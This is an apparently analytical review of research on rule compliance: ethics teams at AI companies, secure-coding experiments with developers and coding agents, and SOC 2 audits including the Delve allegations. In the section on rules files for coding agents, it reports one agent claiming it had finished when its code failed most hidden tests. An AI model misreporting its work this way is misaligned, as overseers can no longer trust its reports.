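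Ahlawat and colleagues give several examples of how little weight an expert's findings can carry. An applied scientist who joined an important launch three months before the release date was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. The same scientist described product teams that denied ethics staff access to a version of the system like the one customers would use, so the staff had to write scripts to collect its output from outside. In a dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and replies because people might misuse them. The product team saw handling those requests as an exciting feature to sell. It kept the feature and accepted tighter limits elsewhere.

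Product teams also have reasonable arguments. Siva, a director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed for an outside view, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that a small team can't audit every product and that each product team has its own standards and launch reviews. He also claimed that ethical problems rarely surface at a well-managed company, which is hard to believe because academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. But he is right about the limits of a small team, and some ethics staff agree that product managers should decide. The scientist who heard that the findings didn't matter was frustrated when teams cut corners to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the final decision, since a model also has to be useful and affordable.

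More authority would probably help, up to a point. Ahlawat and colleagues found that where companies had made a responsible AI review a normal part of release, product teams expected it and had to think about harms beforehand. Ethics staff also had more leverage in negotiations, although disputes over who owned the decision continued. At the organisation in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, by contrast, data scientists did only the minimum when their managers asked them directly. Sanna Ali, who conducted the interviews for her study, favours compulsory early reviews but warns in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) that a team may tick the steps it is willing to take and ignore those that need hard thought.

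The studies can't show which of the four causes matters most, partly because each group of people sees a different part of the problem. Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues spoke mainly to ethics staff, who would naturally blame a lack of power when a rule is ignored. The researchers who watched data scientists at work found people who thought the rule was irrelevant. Product managers might well have blamed deadlines. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached also declined to be interviewed, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may be missing the companies that control their staff most tightly.

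### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how the causes can combine. Suppose that a team follows the testing rule if

c < b + p × L

where c is the cost of complying, b is the team's own benefit from the test, p is the chance that somebody notices if the team skips it, and L is the loss to the team if somebody does. All the figures below are invented, and c, b and L are in days of work. For both teams, testing costs 10 days and getting caught costs 20.

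| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Own benefit, b | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that someone notices, p | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| b + p × L | 4 + 10 = 14 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Complies if testing costs 10 days | Yes | No |
| Complies if testing costs 2 days | Yes | Yes |

Two well-meaning teams might be subject to the same rule but work in different circumstances. Team A might build a chatbot for business customers who complain about bad answers, and work closely with the central team. Team B might build a small internal tool that the central team has never heard of.

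The company could get Team B to follow the rule in several ways. If testing still takes 10 days, the company would have to raise the chance of noticing a violation from 0.1 to more than 0.45, or the team's loss when caught from 20 days to more than 90. Persuasion alone would have to raise Team B's own benefit from testing from 1 day to more than 8. A vivid story that raised it to 5 would still leave the team with only 7 days' worth of reasons to do 10 days of testing. With these numbers, cutting testing to 2 days would be enough by itself.

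The four explanations affect different terms. Where a company adopted a rule for appearance, nobody checks whether teams follow it, so p is low. Where goals reward only growth, ten days of testing has a high c and a low b for the team. A rule that seems irrelevant has a low b, and one that really doesn't fit the product also has a high c. A central team without authority can do little to raise p or L.

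The model leaves out a lot, including performative compliance. Suppose Team A can file a report without testing, which takes one day and lowers its chance of getting caught from 0.5 to 0.1. It then expects to lose 3 days, one for the report and two for the risk of getting caught. It would lose 6 days by testing properly, after subtracting the benefit, and an expected 10 by doing nothing, so the empty report is its best choice. If proper testing took only 2 days, Team A would gain 2 days overall by testing, which would then be the better choice.

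The formula also assumes that the team knows about the rule and can estimate the numbers, but the participant who worked on code generation would have set b to zero before he read the stories. It also treats the team as one person. The engineer who does the testing, the product manager who wants the launch and the manager who takes the blame may be three different people, and one of them may have changed jobs before any loss occurs. Finally, the formula leaves out people who test because they think they should, regardless of the calculation.

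The formula includes harm to users only if that harm affects the team through b or L. It can therefore be rational for a team to skip a test that would have prevented serious harm. A team may also accept a two-day test because it finds very little and so adds little further work.

### Whether there is a gap to explain

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) dispute the calculation's assumption that everyone agrees on what complying means. They think people work out what a principle requires while they are building something, so it is misleading to picture a fixed principle at the top of an organisation and a practice below that falls short of it.

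In one study, researchers interviewed 14 people who develop or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Because people in this field share a moral purpose, indifference or commercial pressure can't explain all their differences. One interviewee's organisation built a chatbot for people who may be victims. The designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, includes a quick-exit button, and resets after two hours of inactivity. Another interviewee, who gathers intelligence from the dark web and other sources, wanted to combine as many personal traces as possible to find victims, and regarded strict data protection as a hindrance. Both cared about exploited people but drew opposite conclusions about privacy.

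Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which a concern can disappear. First, people may not notice it, as when an investigator had almost nothing to say about whether his indicators could lead to racial profiling. Second, they may notice it but decide that something else matters more. Third, they may want to act but lack the money or the mandate, or leave the matter to whoever uses the system. Fourth, they may build a safeguard that doesn't last, like the tools one interviewee saw abandoned after staff left. More training might help at the first point but would be useless at the third.

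They also point out that some of the most important decisions leave nothing in the finished tool for a reviewer to assess. One team considered having its tool photograph workers to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff liked the idea, but the developers judged that the photographs could put workers at too much risk and left the feature out.

The criticism applies better to some rules than to others. If a rule requires a test for harmful output before launch, a team either ran the test or didn't, and "gap" is a fair word for that difference. The criticism is stronger when teams have to decide what counts as harmful. One team might count every personal detail that its product reveals as a failure, while another counts every warning sign that its product withholds. Both could test carefully, file honest reports and ship products that treat the same user in opposite ways. The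 study can't show how teams respond to the same mandate, because its interviewees worked for different organisations and no single internal mandate covered them all.

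## Do secure-coding standards and training change the code that gets written?

A secure-coding standard is a set of written rules for avoiding known kinds of security flaws in code. These rules are usually much more definite than a rule about harmful output, so teams have less room to disagree about what compliance means. Software security is therefore a good test of whether a clear rule is enough to get compliance. In experiments, developers asked for one specific protection were much more likely to include it, although often in a weak form. There is far less evidence that general standards or training improve code, and some correct rules are very hard for anyone to follow.

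### A rule that depends on distant code

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes the CERT standard for programs written in C, which includes the rule *MEM30-C. Do not access freed memory*. A C program reserves a block of memory when it needs one and frees it when finished, so the computer can reuse it. If the program later reads from the old address, the result is unpredictable. SEI says attackers can sometimes exploit this mistake and rates its severity as high.

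Hardly anyone would dispute the rule, but a careful developer can still break it. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, which draws on a decade of work at Google, gives an example. Dozens of people maintain a large program in C++, a language related to C. Under certain conditions the program never frees some blocks of memory, so it uses more and more. A developer finds the point where the program seems to have finished with these blocks and adds code to free them there. But another part of the program uses the blocks later. The developer didn't change that part and may not have known about it, but it now breaks the rule because it uses memory that has already been freed.

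To follow the rule here, the developer would have to know what the rest of the program does with the memory. Rereading the standard wouldn't help, because the developer already believed nothing would use those blocks again. A colleague who reviewed only the changed lines would see a sensible repair. SEI lists several tools that look for this mistake, but Kern argues that automated checks find only a fraction of such flaws in large systems.

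The number of opportunities for error also matters, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has 1,000 places where a developer could make a mistake like this, and developers get each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, the program will contain one flaw on average and have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Kern concludes that neither educating developers nor looking for flaws afterwards has worked, because the same kinds of flaw stay near the top of industry rankings year after year. The rankings are weak evidence, since a flaw can become much rarer and still keep its place if the others become rarer too. They also can't show how many flaws developers would have written without training. The article instead recommends programming interfaces that make some flaws impossible to write, and the Google team whose work it describes built them. The freed-memory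 example is more persuasive than the rankings because the developer knows the rule and still makes the mistake.

### Asking developers for one protection

Many security rules are easier to follow because they concern a few lines in one place. For example, a website should run each password through a hash function and store only the result, which is hard to turn back into the password. Otherwise, a thief who copied the database could log in as anyone. The website should also add random data, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different results, and use a slow hash function so that guessing takes longer. Free software libraries such as bcrypt do all of this, so written instructions should work for password storage if they work for any security rule.

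Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to build the registration page for a university social network. Their 2018 follow-up brought the total to 40. The researchers told half of the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. Of the 20 who were told, 12 managed some level of protection. None of the other 20 stored passwords securely, and only two tried.

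The students knew they were in a study, and 15 of the 28 who left passwords unprotected said they would have acted differently for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up and hiring freelance developers for €100 or €200. The freelancers did not routinely protect passwords even for an apparently real client. Excluding one who suspected a study, 13 of the 21 asked for secure storage used a hash function in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't asked.

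Using any hash function is a low standard, though. Five of the 13 used MD5, an outdated function, without a salt. The researchers also scored the code out of seven, and a later study from the same line of research treats six points as the industry standard. Five of the 21 freelancers who received the instruction met that standard on their first attempt, compared with 2 of the 21 who didn't receive it.

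The effect of asking for secure storage may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers assigned freelancers to groups before offering them the job, and many turned it down. At €100, 11 of 31 accepted when the offer mentioned secure storage, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. Developers who expected to struggle with security may have refused offers that mentioned it, leaving a more capable group.

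Some of the developers who took the job misunderstood what protecting a password meant. Eight stored passwords in Base64, a way of rewriting data in different characters that anyone can reverse, and one of them said, "It is very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also found developers who stored passwords insecurely while believing they were following best practice.

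By 2024, many developers could consult an AI assistant. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 80 freelancers. They told the freelancers about the research and randomly assigned them to four groups of 20.

| Instruction | First version left passwords in plain text | First version met the industry standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
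| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

One sentence about security made a very large difference, although half of the developers who received only that sentence still fell short of the industry standard. Telling developers to use AI, without mentioning security, didn't help. The researchers also watched 21 students do the task in a laboratory and saw how AI can fail to help. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to one student in the middle of an answer about making the page work, and the student adopted every suggestion except that one. Two others had asked for secure storage but couldn't get the bcrypt library working, so they asked ChatGPT for an option that needed no outside library, and one of them ended up with an unsalted hash.

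Among the freelancers who were told to use an AI tool and also given a security instruction, all 13 who used AI protected the passwords in some way at the first attempt, while six of the seven who didn't use it sent plain text. Yardim and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps when developers also have a security instruction. It may help, but the seven who didn't use AI had already ignored one instruction, so they may have been more likely to ignore the other.

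The experiments suggest that developers leave passwords unprotected for two main reasons. Many don't think about security or don't see it as part of the job, and mentioning it in the task largely fixes that. Others try but choose a weak method, because they misunderstand the problem or the better library is awkward to install. Training could plausibly help people who think Base64 is encryption, but none of these experiments trained some developers and left others untrained, so they can't show how much. General experience doesn't seem to be a substitute for training. Among the 2019 freelancers, neither years of Java programming nor earlier work on password storage had a detectable effect, though the study was too small to rule out an effect.

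A company's standard is also likely to have less effect than these instructions did. The researchers gave developers one rule in the task description, just before they started. A company standard may contain hundreds of rules on an internal website, and a developer has to remember that one of them applies to the current task.

### What developers know about the rules

Surveys suggest that many developers don't know the standards well. For *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 194 industry developers between March and September 2020. Only 28.9 per cent of those who worked mainly in C or C++ knew the CERT standard, which contains the freed-memory rule. Among Python and Java developers, 40 per cent knew the guidance from OWASP, an organisation that publishes a widely used list of common web security flaws. These figures don't measure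 compliance, since a developer can avoid using freed memory without knowing which document forbids it.

The surveyed developers then answered questions about three common flaws in their main language. In about 71 per cent of answers they said they knew of the flaw, but in only about half did they say they could recognise it in code, and in about half that they could write code without it. For example, 29 of the 33 C programmers said they knew about reading or writing outside a block of memory, and 17 thought they could spot it.

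Even these figures are probably too high, because developers in the password experiments misjudged their own habits. In the 2026 experiment, 31 of the 40 freelancers told to store passwords securely said they would have done so anyway. Of the 40 who weren't told, 32 submitted code that stored them in plain text. In the 2019 study, 30 freelancers said they protected passwords without being asked, but 14 of them had just submitted an insecure first version. A company that surveys its developers about a safeguard will probably get similarly unreliable answers.

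Gasiba and colleagues also asked why developers didn't use secure-coding guidelines. The most common reasons included that security wasn't a requirement (12 people) and that the company focused on products (9). Four people mentioned limited knowledge. Respondents mostly rejected the idea that they could skip guidelines to deliver faster. The researchers report general agreement that ignoring guidelines is more acceptable when they are unreasonable, but the average answers were close to neutral.

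Knowing that a company has a rule is different from knowing what the rule says. For an earlier pilot, *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry*, Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021) questioned 59 developers from three companies that make software for critical infrastructure. The developers were attending secure coding workshops and had been to an average of 1.6 security training events in the previous five years. While 85.5 per cent agreed that secure coding guidelines were important, only 48.2 per cent said they knew their company required them, and 36.5 per cent said that anyone checked compliance in their projects. As in Verì's study, some employers may have had no such rule.

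Gasiba and colleagues conclude that developers need more education in secure coding, which isn't surprising, since the lead author works at Siemens and designs training games on the subject. The surveys show that many developers don't know the standards, but they don't compare the code of those who do with the code of those who don't. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether a good course would prevent many flaws or whether developers would forget it within a month.

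### When the request arrives

A company can also ask developers to fix insecure code after they write it. Both freelancer studies included this step whenever a developer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. In the 2019 study, 12 of the 18 developers asked for a fix switched to a hash function. The other six used Base64 or reversible encryption, neither of which counted as secure. The typical developer took just over three hours to handle the request. One took ten minutes, and another asked for an extra €20.

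The response was even stronger in the later study, where 35 of 41 people sent a new version. In the group that had started with no instruction, the number meeting the industry standard rose from 4 to 13 out of 20, slightly more than the 10 who met it at the first attempt in the group told about security from the start. With groups this small, the difference between 13 and 10 could easily be chance, but the late request was clearly worth making.

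However, the conditions were very favourable. The client contacted each developer about one specific fault in code they had just finished, before accepting the work. Someone also had to inspect every submission. The researchers deliberately acted like clients who knew little about security, so in 2019 they accepted anything that looked hashed, including unsalted MD5. A late check depends on the checker's knowledge, and these checkers could miss most of the difference between weak and strong protection.

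Suppose instead that a security team scans all of a company's code once a year and sends out a list of 500 warnings. Some of the people who wrote the code will have left, and the others will have new deadlines and will have to work out what the code was for before they can tell whether a warning is real. In Kern's example, a warning during code review would reach the developer while they still remembered the memory leak. A year later, a colleague might see only a line that frees some memory and not know what would happen if they removed it. Neither freelancer study tested a delay of months, so they can't show how quickly developers become less willing or able to fix a fault.

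Kern adds that many thorough checks are too slow to run before a developer adds a change to the shared code. Finding a flaw afterward can still protect users if somebody fixes it. But it doesn't reduce the rate at which developers add new flaws, so the security team may never catch up.

The warning can also come while the developer is still writing the code. Naiakshina and colleagues describe a controlled online experiment with 53 participants, in which Gorski and others built security warnings and advice into a programming interface, the set of commands through which a developer uses someone else's code. Of the participants who received a warning, 73 per cent improved their insecure code. Such a warning doesn't depend on anyone remembering a standard or on a reviewer noticing the fault. But the mistake has to be detected automatically, which is much easier for an outdated password function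 than for the use of freed memory.

### Written rules for coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, now do much of the coding. Companies can put security instructions in the prompt or in a rules file that the agent reads at the start of each job. Agents don't have to remember a security course, so written rules might work better on them than on people.

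*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) is the largest direct test of this. Andročec wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, build each one twice, once from a prompt that described only the application and once from a prompt that added a fixed paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords, checking user input and setting secure cookies. Automated scanners then examined all 400 applications.

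| | Without security paragraph | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Average scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| Average outside packages per application | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |

Andročec found that the paragraph cut the number of findings by 35 per cent after adjusting for the agent, the language and the complexity of the application, with a similar effect for both agents. This is a good result for a paragraph that takes almost no effort to add. Earlier, smaller tests had mixed results, and one across five models and four programming languages found no significant reduction.

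The scanners report possible problems, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. Most of the improvement was in settings such as security headers, which are instructions a website sends to the browser. The paragraph explicitly told the agents to set these headers, and the scanners check for them. The reduction therefore shows that the agents followed the instructions, but real risk could have fallen by more or less than 35 per cent.

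To meet some of the security paragraph's requirements, the agents also installed outside packages, many of which depended on other packages with known flaws. Some of the installed packages were unnecessary. Among applications without user accounts, 36 of 38 included a login or session package when the prompt contained the security paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 when it didn't. Even the prompt for a page that greeted a visitor by name told the agent to hash passwords. A human developer would probably have ignored that instruction, but the agents often built something to satisfy it.

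A more specific instruction might avoid much of this. The new warnings came mainly from three packages, and each had an alternative that did the same job without the parts that caused the warnings. The 12 applications that used only the alternatives had no high-severity package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1 each. Andročec suggests naming the safer packages in the prompt. The idea is promising but untested, because he noticed the pattern afterwards and one agent built 11 of the 12 applications.

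*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a one-page, 278-word rules file on four coding agents. Automated checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code, but none of the agents wrote a real bug of the kind under study, with or without the file, so the test couldn't show whether the file reduced such bugs. The rules may also have a drawback, since one agent working under them reported that it had finished when its code failed most of the hidden tests. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

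*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how securely AI agents add features to existing programs, which is harder than building a small application from nothing. The study took 186 features that human programmers had once written insecurely and later fixed, removed each from its project and asked agents to write it again. Tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it avoided the original flaw. The agent that most often wrote working code, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, did so on 57 per cent of the tasks, but its code both worked and was secure on only 11.8 per cent. Every agent received a general reminder to consider security, so the study can't show what effect the reminder had.

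When the researchers told this agent which type of flaw to avoid in each task, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent, or by about six tasks out of 186. When the agent had to work out for itself which flaws were likely, the share was 14.5 per cent, but working solutions fell from 57 to 50 per cent. Some code that had been both working and secure stopped working. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may respond better to such hints.

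One of the failures shows why naming a flaw may not be enough. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular tool for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does an otherwise unnecessary calculation so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version replied immediately. It handled passwords correctly, but an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. As with the freed memory, the danger depends on what happens elsewhere, here on how long the rest of the login process takes.

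Andročec thinks that security instructions help most when an agent is choosing the basic settings of a new application, and less when those settings already exist. This would explain why his results were so much better than those of Zhao and colleagues. But his agents used newer models, and counting scanner findings is an easier test than checking for a specific flaw, so we can't tell from the comparison whether he is right.

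*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents write more secure code when the surrounding code contains relevant secure examples, and less secure code when the examples are insecure, even when nobody tells them to follow its style. In real projects, insecure code influenced agents more when they were told to follow existing conventions. A company that puts "match the existing style" in its rules file, which is ordinary advice for human developers, may therefore lead its agents to copy old flaws.

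## Do audits such as SOC 2 change engineering practice?

A company may adopt a secure-coding standard but never check whether its developers follow it. An audit brings in an outsider to check. SOC 2 is the usual audit for companies that handle other businesses' data, and customers often ask for the report before they sign a contract. Research on financial audits suggests that stricter testing of computer systems reduces data breaches, but it doesn't show that SOC 2 has the same effect. A company can also pass a SOC 2 examination while some of its teams ignore the rules.

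### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, explains the demand for SOC reports with the example of Capital One. The bank stores account balances with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and needs to know that AWS protects the data. Letting every customer inspect its systems would seriously disrupt AWS, so AWS pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine the systems and write reports for its corporate customers. No law requires this, though a company without a report may lose sales.

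The company first chooses the system and subjects that the examination will cover. SOC 2 can address security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data correctly), confidentiality and privacy, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A company that sells payroll software and a chatbot can include only the payroll software. Customers then learn nothing about the chatbot from the report, even if the company displays the same SOC 2 badge next to both products.

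Next, the company describes the system and lists its controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes criteria that set general aims, and the company writes specific controls meant to meet them. AWS listed 92 controls in one examination, including controls for encrypted data transfers, software development and the assessment of hacking threats. One company might require a second engineer to approve every code change, while another might require a senior engineer to approve changes to the most sensitive systems. The auditor has to judge whether each company's controls are adequate, but then tests the company against the controls it wrote.

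In a Type I examination, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date, so a company can pass with a rule it adopted last week. A Type II examination also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. To test the approval rule, the auditor would ask for a list of all code changes released in that period, pick some and look for a record of each approval. For other controls, the auditor might inspect settings, interview staff or watch someone carry out a procedure.

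A SOC 2 report contains the auditor's opinion, a signed statement by management, a description of the system, and a list of the controls with the auditor's tests and results. Customers should read the results as well as the opinion, because an auditor can give a favourable opinion and still record individual failures. Many companies call themselves "SOC 2 compliant", but the Journal of Accountancy points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance".

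### What a sample can miss

Suppose a company released thousands of code changes during the audit period, and 5 per cent of them skipped the required review. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random, each has a 95 per cent chance of having been reviewed, so the chance that the auditor finds no failures is 0.95 to the power 25, or about 28 per cent.

| Share of changes that skipped review | Chance that a random sample of 25 shows no failure |
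|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

A sample of this size will almost certainly expose a rule that engineers widely ignore, but it will often miss one they ignore occasionally. If 5 per cent of changes skip review, the auditor would need to check 59 changes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. A company may have dozens of controls, and this sample would test only one of them.

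Samples are even worse at showing differences between teams. Suppose that 190 of a company's 200 product teams review every change, the other 10 review none, and all the teams release the same number of changes. Again, 5 per cent of changes skip review. A random sample of 25 changes will include at most one unreviewed change about 64 per cent of the time. The company will probably explain a single missing approval as a slip, although ten teams never follow the rule. It could find those teams much more easily by counting approvals in its own release software.

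The auditor also needs a complete list of software changes. If engineers release urgent fixes by a separate route that the list leaves out, even a very large sample from the list will miss them. A good auditor therefore compares the company's list with the release system's records.

Finally, an approval record shows only that someone approved the change. If a colleague approved the faulty memory repair in Kern's example, the auditor would correctly record that the control had worked, even though the program still had a security flaw.

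### Evidence from financial audits

The best evidence that audits affect security comes from financial audits. Auditors of public companies have to test the computer systems behind the financial figures, checking who can access them and who approves changes to the programs, because anyone who can alter the records can falsify the accounts. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) examines whether better testing of these systems also helps prevent data breaches.

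Companies that pay for good auditors may also spend more on security, so comparing them with companies that have bad auditors wouldn't isolate the auditor's effect. Liu therefore looked at two kinds of events that improved auditors without directly changing their clients. In the first, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects auditors of public companies, found faults in how an auditor tested IT systems. In the second, one of an auditor's clients had a data breach, which might teach the auditor what to look for at the rest. In both cases, clients of the auditors that improved their testing became significantly less likely to have a breach.

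An earlier working paper with the same title by Liu (2023) estimates the size of the effect, although its inspection test was different. The PCAOB first inspected different auditors in different years, so Liu compared clients of auditors that had been inspected with clients of those that hadn't yet been. Clients of inspected auditors were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach in a given year, a fall of about 20 per cent by Liu's calculation. After a breach at one client, the auditor's clients in other states were 0.7 points, or about 40 per cent, less likely to have one, though this effect took at least two years to appear. Liu looked at other states because nearby companies might have learned about the breach without the auditor's help.

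These figures are quite uncertain. The inspection result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and breaches started to fall in the period before the inspection. Some companies may have tightened their controls because they expected stricter audits, but something else may also have been reducing breaches. The result for auditors who learned from a breach was no longer significant once Liu allowed for conditions changing differently in each state, although the estimate grew. Still, two tests based on different events gave results in the same direction, so better auditing probably prevents some breaches.

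It is less clear that better auditing changes how engineers write code. Only about a quarter of the breaches in the working paper involved hacking or malware. The rest included lost laptops, data sent to the wrong person and employees misusing their access. The effect was slightly larger for these other breaches, though Liu warns that this may only reflect the larger number of cases. A company could prevent many of them by encrypting laptops and removing access that people no longer need, without changing its software.

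Liu couldn't observe the companies' internal procedures, but interviewed 36 people, including 25 internal or external auditors. The interviewees described two ways an audit might help. An auditor who finds a weakness in the financial systems may alert the company to the same weakness elsewhere, and a company that expects a strict audit has a reason to set up better controls beforehand. These controls tend to spread, because it is hard to introduce them for financial data and leave them out everywhere else. This is plausible, although auditors have an interest in saying audits work.

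SOC 2 is voluntary, whereas the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of those accounts, while oversight of SOC 2 auditors relies largely on peer review, in which one accountant checks another firm's work. All the companies Liu studied already had auditors, and breaches fell when those auditors improved. The study therefore supports stricter auditing but can't show that simply having an audit makes a company safer.

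Neither Liu nor Schoenfeld isolates the effect of SOC 2. Schoenfeld shows which large American companies buy SOC audits and how much they pay, but not whether the audits made them more secure. Comparing companies with and without a report would make that hard to determine, because companies that buy SOC audits tend to process sensitive data for other businesses, which makes them attractive targets, but they may also have been more careful to begin with. A fairer test would compare products at the same company before and after each was added to the audit.

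### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports many failures may lose the client. Schoenfeld mentions rare research on audits outside finance, by Esther Duflo and colleagues, on environmental audits in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors.

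For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors under the usual system, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the new arrangement very likely caused the difference. But they changed several things at once, so the main result can't show how much each change contributed.

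The same reform might improve SOC 2, but it may not work as well. A second inspector can take another reading at a chimney, but it is harder to repeat a code review from four months ago or to tell whether the reviewer was paying attention.

SOC 2 auditors also face pressure from companies that sell software for preparing for an examination. The software can save time by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems, so the client doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. But the vendors often refer clients to accounting firms, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. An accounting firm that insists on more time may get fewer referrals. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some firms would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman has a commercial reason to criticise those firms because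 it competes with them, but a dispute over one vendor soon raised the same concern.

### The Delve allegations

Delve is a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of its clients that their confidential reports were fraudulent and had been accessible through a public spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and assured clients that their audits were valid.

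In March 2026, an anonymous author who said they worked for one of those clients published *Delve*, a long analysis of the leaked files (DeepDelver, 2026). It alleged that the start-up supplied fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that accounting firms signed the reports without properly checking them.

The same stock sentence about security software that scans devices appeared in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. Two other stock sentences, one of them ungrammatical, appeared in 492 and 493 reports. This is good evidence that the reports used a common template, but it doesn't measure how similar they were overall. DeepDelver makes the broader claim that clients supplied only a signature, a short company description and two diagrams, and that the rest was copied.

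The test results are more worrying. An auditor can't test some controls if the event they are meant for never happens. For example, an auditor can't test how a company follows its security incident plan if it has no incidents. DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports gave this reason for not testing the same four controls. According to the reports, none of the 259 clients had a security incident, significantly changed key staff or responsibilities, or lost a customer. Even if each client independently had a 98 per cent chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about half of one per cent.

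Because these were drafts, the identical results could be careless drafting that the auditors corrected after testing the controls. But if the auditors signed the drafts unchanged, customers received test results that nobody had obtained. DeepDelver alleges that they did sign them, and also describes drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system.

DeepDelver's account of their own company, if it is accurate, is a detailed example of performative compliance. Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and a list of ten default risks. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were wrong because correcting them would have taken a week. Delve also marked some employees as trained and their laptops as secure when the employees had done nothing.

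DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually agreed to $6,000, including a second security standard and a simulated attack. Among the large companies that Schoenfeld studied, SOC audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees. At $300 an hour, that would pay for 3,000 hours of work, while $6,000 would pay for 20. A start-up has far fewer systems to examine and software can do some of the work, so a low price doesn't prove that an audit is bad, but it leaves an accountant very little time to test anything independently.

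Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that overlap between reports was expected, that auditors had provided the templates, and that clients were responsible for checking and changing the draft documents. Delve also said that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. It later accused DeepDelver of mixing fabricated claims with selective screenshots. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the founders called the posts a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and one of the founders described the removal as "parting ways".

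Templates would explain why the reports described similar controls in similar words, but not why 259 test results were identical, unless the auditors were supposed to replace that text. Only the final reports and the auditors' working papers could settle the question. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stressed that the allegations remained unproven.

The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services, which it didn't name. It said it would act against any members who had broken professional standards, and that it helps state regulators deal with unlicensed firms. It made no finding against Delve or its auditors in the notice.

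The AICPA also changed its advice on peer review in May 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may now select several of a firm's SOC 2 examinations, often about five, and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work didn't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or have an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA planned to start contacting review leaders directly in June.

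Comparing reports is a sensible way to catch copying, because one copied report may look normal by itself. But an auditor could use a language model to vary the wording of each report and still not test the controls. The new advice also lets clients choose their auditors, often on a vendor's recommendation. The advice resembles the repeated measurements in Gujarat, but without the random assignment and the central fund.

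In DeepDelver's account, some large customers accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it, but others asked for evidence, such as the results of the simulated attack, which had never taken place. The company then hurried to do some of the security work properly, and lost several deals because it couldn't finish in time. If this account is right, a few demanding customers changed the company's practices more than its audit did.

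### What audits can get companies to do

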